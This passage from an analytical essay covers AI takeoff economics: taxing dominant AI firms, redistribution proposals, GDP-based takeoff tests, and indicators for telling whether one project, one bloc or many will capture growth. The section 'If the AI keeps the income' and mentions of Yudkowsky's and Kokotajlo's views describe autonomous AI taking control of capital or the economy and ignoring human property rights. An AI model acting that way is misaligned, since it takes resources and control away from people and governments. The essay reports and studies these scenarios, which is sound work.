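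So one dominant firm might be easier to tax than many competing ones. It would also be harder to govern, because it could lobby against the tax, threaten to move, or withhold services the government depended on. Bostrom has proposed merging frontier AI companies into a few publicly traded firms, or one, that governments would regulate like utilities. This would resemble the single firm with 1,000 shareholders only if ordinary people owned the shares. Public trading doesn't ensure that, as the American figures show.

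Borders also limit what each government can tax. If the winning firm is American, the United States can tax it and pay its own citizens, but people elsewhere depend on what their governments can collect from its local operations. When AI production is spread across many countries, more governments have something to tax, but each has a reason to undercut the others' tax rates.

Fast growth would make it easier to escape a tax on capital. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, since they wouldn't need to be near skilled workers. Land and other natural resources can't move, but they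 earn only about 5% of income, so taxing them couldn't replace most of what workers would lose.

### Income, capital or tokens

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main redistribution proposals in a model where production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Once AI can do all the thinking, physical capital becomes the bottleneck because thinking is abundant. Physical capital's share of income then approaches 100%, while the shares of human labour and AI software approach zero.

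If this is right, competition between AI developers would do little to spread income in the long run. Even if it drove the price of AI down to almost nothing, the owners of chips and robots would still collect nearly all the income.

A token tax, which charges for the use of AI models, could reduce inequality at first. It might do so by more than a capital tax would, because ownership of AI is more concentrated than ownership of capital. But its effect would eventually fade away as AI software's share of income fell.

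A universal basic income, an equal cash payment to everyone, does little by itself in this analysis, because its effect depends on who pays for it. It works better when funded from capital income. If all income came from capital, a 50% tax returned equally to everyone would halve the income gap between any two people. The payment would have to grow with capital income, and capital owners would have an incentive to lobby against that.

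Universal basic capital would instead give everyone a share of the capital, so their income would grow automatically as capital did. Growiec and colleagues think these shares shouldn't be transferable, since otherwise some people would sell theirs and ownership would become concentrated again. They also describe a proposal to make large firms contribute to a public fund according to their sales in a country. A company couldn't avoid contributing by moving its factories, but a country with few customers wouldn't receive much.

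### If the AI keeps the income

These policies all assume that people or governments can claim the income from capital. Growiec and colleagues also consider a "dual" economy, in which autonomous AI controls and invests the income from its own work. The AI might take this control, or its owners might hand it over because companies that let AI make more decisions win more customers. Many competing projects might be no safer than one in this respect, since competition would give owners a reason to hand over control.

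People could keep all their property and still end up with a negligible share of the economy. Suppose AI systems own 1% of all capital and increase their holdings by 50% a year, while human-owned capital grows by 10%. The AI systems would own more than half of the total after 15 years, even though people would own about four times as much as at the start.

Inequality among people might fall in this economy, because people would no longer own most of the fast-growing capital. For people in a country with little capital of its own, it might make no difference whether autonomous AIs or foreigners own that capital. In the equations Growiec and colleagues use, income that goes to an autonomous AI affects a country's residents in the same way as income that goes to foreign owners.

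In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood treat taxing such systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch from a growing stock. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value the future compared with the present. The tax also requires a government that can still make the AI pay. If AI took over the economy and ignored human property rights, as in the last scenario that Growiec and colleagues describe, it would decide how much income people received, if any.

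## What each view predicts that could be measured

Useful tests are those that could separate the views before one company or country has 99% of world output. The best known is Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff, that world output will double in four years before it first doubles in one. The full version, which AI Impacts quotes, adds that an eight-year doubling will come before a two-year one.

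### Four years before one

An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year. World output has never grown nearly that fast. *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings of world output since the year 0, and the fastest took 15 years, ending in 1975. The doublings sped up fairly gradually, with none taking less than a third as long as the one before it.

Kokotajlo looked for past cases in which output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. One case comes close: output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 and hadn't doubled in the 1,200 years just before. But it had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200, so even this case doesn't qualify.

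AI could improve gradually and still fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI is a small part of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. AI barely affects total output until shortly before it dominates, so GDP seems to jump.

A reply to that post works out when this would happen. If AI can fully replace people and its output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. In the four years before that, AI's output grows from almost nothing to match people's, which nearly doubles the total, and any growth in human output completes the doubling. The four-year doubling therefore comes first. If AI's output instead grew tenfold a year, just as smoothly, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, and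 no four-year doubling would come before it.

### The case against GDP

Kokotajlo thinks GDP is a poor measure of takeoff speed. He cares most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it will probably come before growth speeds up. A political faction might pay a million dollars a day for an AI, but AI can't take over ordinary jobs until it is cheaper than the people who do them. Building robots and factories also takes years. And if rival superpowers kept their best AI off the market, it would hardly show up in GDP.

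Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but world output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. A commenter replied that Europe was already growing unusually fast. Britain's population grew 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example was weaker than he had thought. The exchange is also a good reason to look at individual countries, since British figures showed a change that was hard to see in world figures.

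Yudkowsky rejects the test for a different reason. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion, he argues that regulation and slow adoption keep GDP on trend whatever happens in laboratories. He says researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy caused most of the remaining delay. He thinks AI would change this only once it was powerful enough to bypass the bureaucracy. He mainly expects that "growth stays at 5%/year" until AI suddenly kills everyone.

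A four-year doubling would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since he said he was happy to argue that none would come first. Ordinary growth is much less informative, because Yudkowsky expects it right up to the end and people who think AI is a normal technology expect it too.

### What world output hides

Christiano's test measures total world output, so even a clear result would leave the distribution of growth mostly unknown. Suppose world output doubles from 100 to 200 in four years, and one country starts with 25. If every country's output doubles, that country still has 25% of the total. If it produces all of the growth itself, its output rises to 125, or 62.5% of the same total.

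GDP can also fail to reflect most of the progress in AI. Suppose AI makes half of the goods in a fixed price index ten times cheaper and doesn't change the other prices. The index falls by 45%. If those goods become 10,000 times cheaper instead, it falls by almost 50%. This thousandfold difference in what AI can do barely changes the index because the other half of the goods now makes up most of its cost.

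### Indicators that compare projects and countries

Better tests would compare leaders with followers, and the table lists eight. Nobody on any side has committed to such a list, so the entries are inferences from each side's arguments.

| Indicator | One project pulls ahead | One bloc pulls ahead | Growth is distributed | Result that would fit all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI progress made by one project | Rises towards 100% | Rises for the bloc, with several projects contributing | Stays split across projects and countries | One project makes a steady 30% |
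| Clock-time leads as progress speeds up | The leader's lead holds steady or grows | Leads shrink inside the bloc but not outside it | Leads shrink everywhere | Neither leads nor the speed of progress change |
| Delay between internal and public models | Grows at the leading project | Grows mainly for foreign customers | Stays short, because rivals compete for customers | Every company delays releases for safety |
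| Mark-up on AI services | Stays high, or the leader stops selling its best models | Low at home and high abroad | Falls towards zero | Old models are cheap and new ones expensive |
| How much use improves models | Matters little, because progress comes from internal research | Matters a lot, mainly for the bloc's companies | Whatever one company learns soon reaches others | Models improve fast for unknown reasons |
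| Reinvestment in hardware | The leader's share of chips rises, unless software is enough | The bloc's share of chips and electricity rises | Followers' hardware grows as fast as the leader's | World spending rises |
| Growth rates across countries | Similar until late, then far apart | The bloc grows faster for years | Similar, or poorer countries grow faster | Growth stays near its recent pace |
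| Labour share of income | Changes little until late | Falls first inside the bloc | Falls as automation spreads, or holds steady | Falls slowly in rich countries |

The labour share is the weakest of these measures, because it can fall as far with ten competing AI firms as with one monopoly. Mark-ups are also hard to interpret, because a company might sell below cost to win customers and raise prices later, and a company that keeps its best model to itself has no mark-up on it.

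Three of the eight relate to Sytsma's recommendation to track how fast AI deployment grows, how heavily countries invest in hardware, and how much models improve through use. In his model, these determine whether a lead fades or compounds, so he thinks they matter more than whether AI has passed a particular milestone.

Sarma and colleagues suggest five other things to watch: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, productivity in the wider economy, spending on training, and abilities relevant to national security. They say, for example, that forecasters who expect AI to take a long time should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. This would be important evidence about speed but much weaker evidence about distribution, since five companies in three countries might all pass 50% in the same month.

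A widening gap also doesn't show that a lead will last, because in Sytsma's model a head start widens the gap at first even if the lead will later fade. Suppose the head start adds 0.5 a year to the log of the technology gap for one year and then stops, and ignore the other feedbacks. If the log gap would otherwise shrink at a continuously compounded 25% a year, the leader is 1.56 times as advanced as the follower after one year. If it would otherwise grow at that rate, the leader is 1.76 times as advanced. An observer with noisy data could easily confuse the two cases. They are much easier to tell apart after another year, when the ratios are 1.41 and 2.07.

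### How much one observation should count

An observation favours one view over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose AI progress doubles in speed while the best Chinese public models go from seven months behind the best American ones to three and a half. The table gives invented probabilities of this happening under each view, and each view starts with a one-third chance of being right.

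| View | Chance of seeing this | Updated chance that the view is right | Chance of seeing this if the best models may be secret | Updated chance that the view is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project pulls ahead | 10% | 11% | 40% | 29% |
| One bloc pulls ahead | 20% | 22% | 40% | 29% |
| Growth is distributed | 60% | 67% | 60% | 43% |

The three views start out equally likely, so each view's updated probability is the probability of the observation under that view divided by the sum of its probabilities under all three. In the first case, the distributed view's updated probability is 60/90, or 67%.

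The last two columns allow for a leader that keeps its best models internal. The gap between public models could then halve even while the leader extended its lead in private, so a halving is less surprising under the first two views. It is now only 1.5 times as likely under the distributed view as under the one-project view, down from six times. Reliable information about unreleased models could therefore be more useful than another year of public rankings.

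### Scoring the predictions of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky made many smaller predictions in their debate, and some can already be checked. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post written when GPT-4 was the leading model, tried to score them by whose views would have left a believer less surprised by what happened.

| What Yudkowsky expected and Hanson doubted | Who the post favours | Complication |
|---|---|---|
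| Cyc, the hand-written database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Cyc still had customers |
| AI will come before brain emulations | Yudkowsky | Both men were very unsure about dates |
| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Two commenters would give this to Yudkowsky |
| An improvement to one AI won't help others much | Hanson | Companies now keep many improvements secret |
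| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Better algorithms were also necessary |
| The right design can do without most human knowledge | Neither clearly | AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without human games, but language models learn from human writing |

The post concludes that Hanson did a little better, although one could argue for anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. Its strongest evidence is about computing power. The amount used to train AI doubled about every six months from 2012 to 2020, and this growth was nearly always essential to progress. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

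The exchange of knowledge between AIs is more doubtful. The post points out that developers can reuse parts of one neural network in another and can average the weights of two related image generators. One commenter objected that two language models can't usefully share their internal representations, and another that companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch.

The second commenter thought only a few results were already clear: Yudkowsky was right to expect AI soon and very general systems, and Hanson was right about the importance of computing power, huge investments, and large projects that sell their products to the world.

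Yudkowsky has also said he predicted in the debate that simple designs would work across many domains. The post's author searched the debate and couldn't find a clear statement of this prediction.

The score has little bearing on who will get the growth. None of these predictions tests whether an AI that does its own research can leave everyone else behind, and the post predates the coding agents that now do a substantial part of that research. Some of Hanson's successes don't favour a distributed takeoff. For example, the need for enormous computing power limits how many projects can compete. The predictions also overlap, so three points for Hanson are not three independent pieces of evidence.

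Clearer predictions would be easier to score next time. Sarma and colleagues propose regular forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. In a tournament on this debate, participants could predict, for example, how many months behind the leader the third-best project will be on a private test in 2028. Past results suggest that general forecasting skill isn't enough to predict AI progress well. When the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, experienced "superforecasters" underestimated progress by more than the other groups did.

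### Who has the data, and when it arrives

Anyone can look up national growth rates, the labour share, the prices of AI services, and much of what large companies spend on hardware. Outsiders can also measure how far one public model is ahead of another. Only the companies know how far ahead their internal models are, how much their systems learn from use, and what the systems cost to run. Outsiders would need that running cost to calculate a mark-up.

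AI companies also hold the best data on how much research AI does. Sarma and colleagues list internal productivity figures, records of code changes, and the kinds of problems researchers give to AI. They suggest that companies record these in a standard format and share them with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. No company has much reason to share first, because the data could help competitors or attract regulation.

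Asking employees how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring it. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, experienced software developers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, but people may still misjudge how much the tools help.

The public indicators that bear most directly on distribution would also arrive last. If the log of the income ratio between two countries grows by 50% a year, a fivefold gap becomes a hundredfold gap in about two years. Governments would have little time to notice the trend in economic statistics, agree on what it means and act.

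Annual reports on AI capability would also be too slow, because a company that trained a new model every three months would go through four generations between reports. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend following many imperfect indicators in near real time, though they advise against using any of them to trigger an automatic response. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them.

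Early action did better in Sytsma's simulations, but a government that acts on early evidence might impose costly restrictions in response to a lead that would have faded anyway. Companies keep private most of the indicators that arrive early enough to help, such as the share of research done by AI and the lead of internal models.
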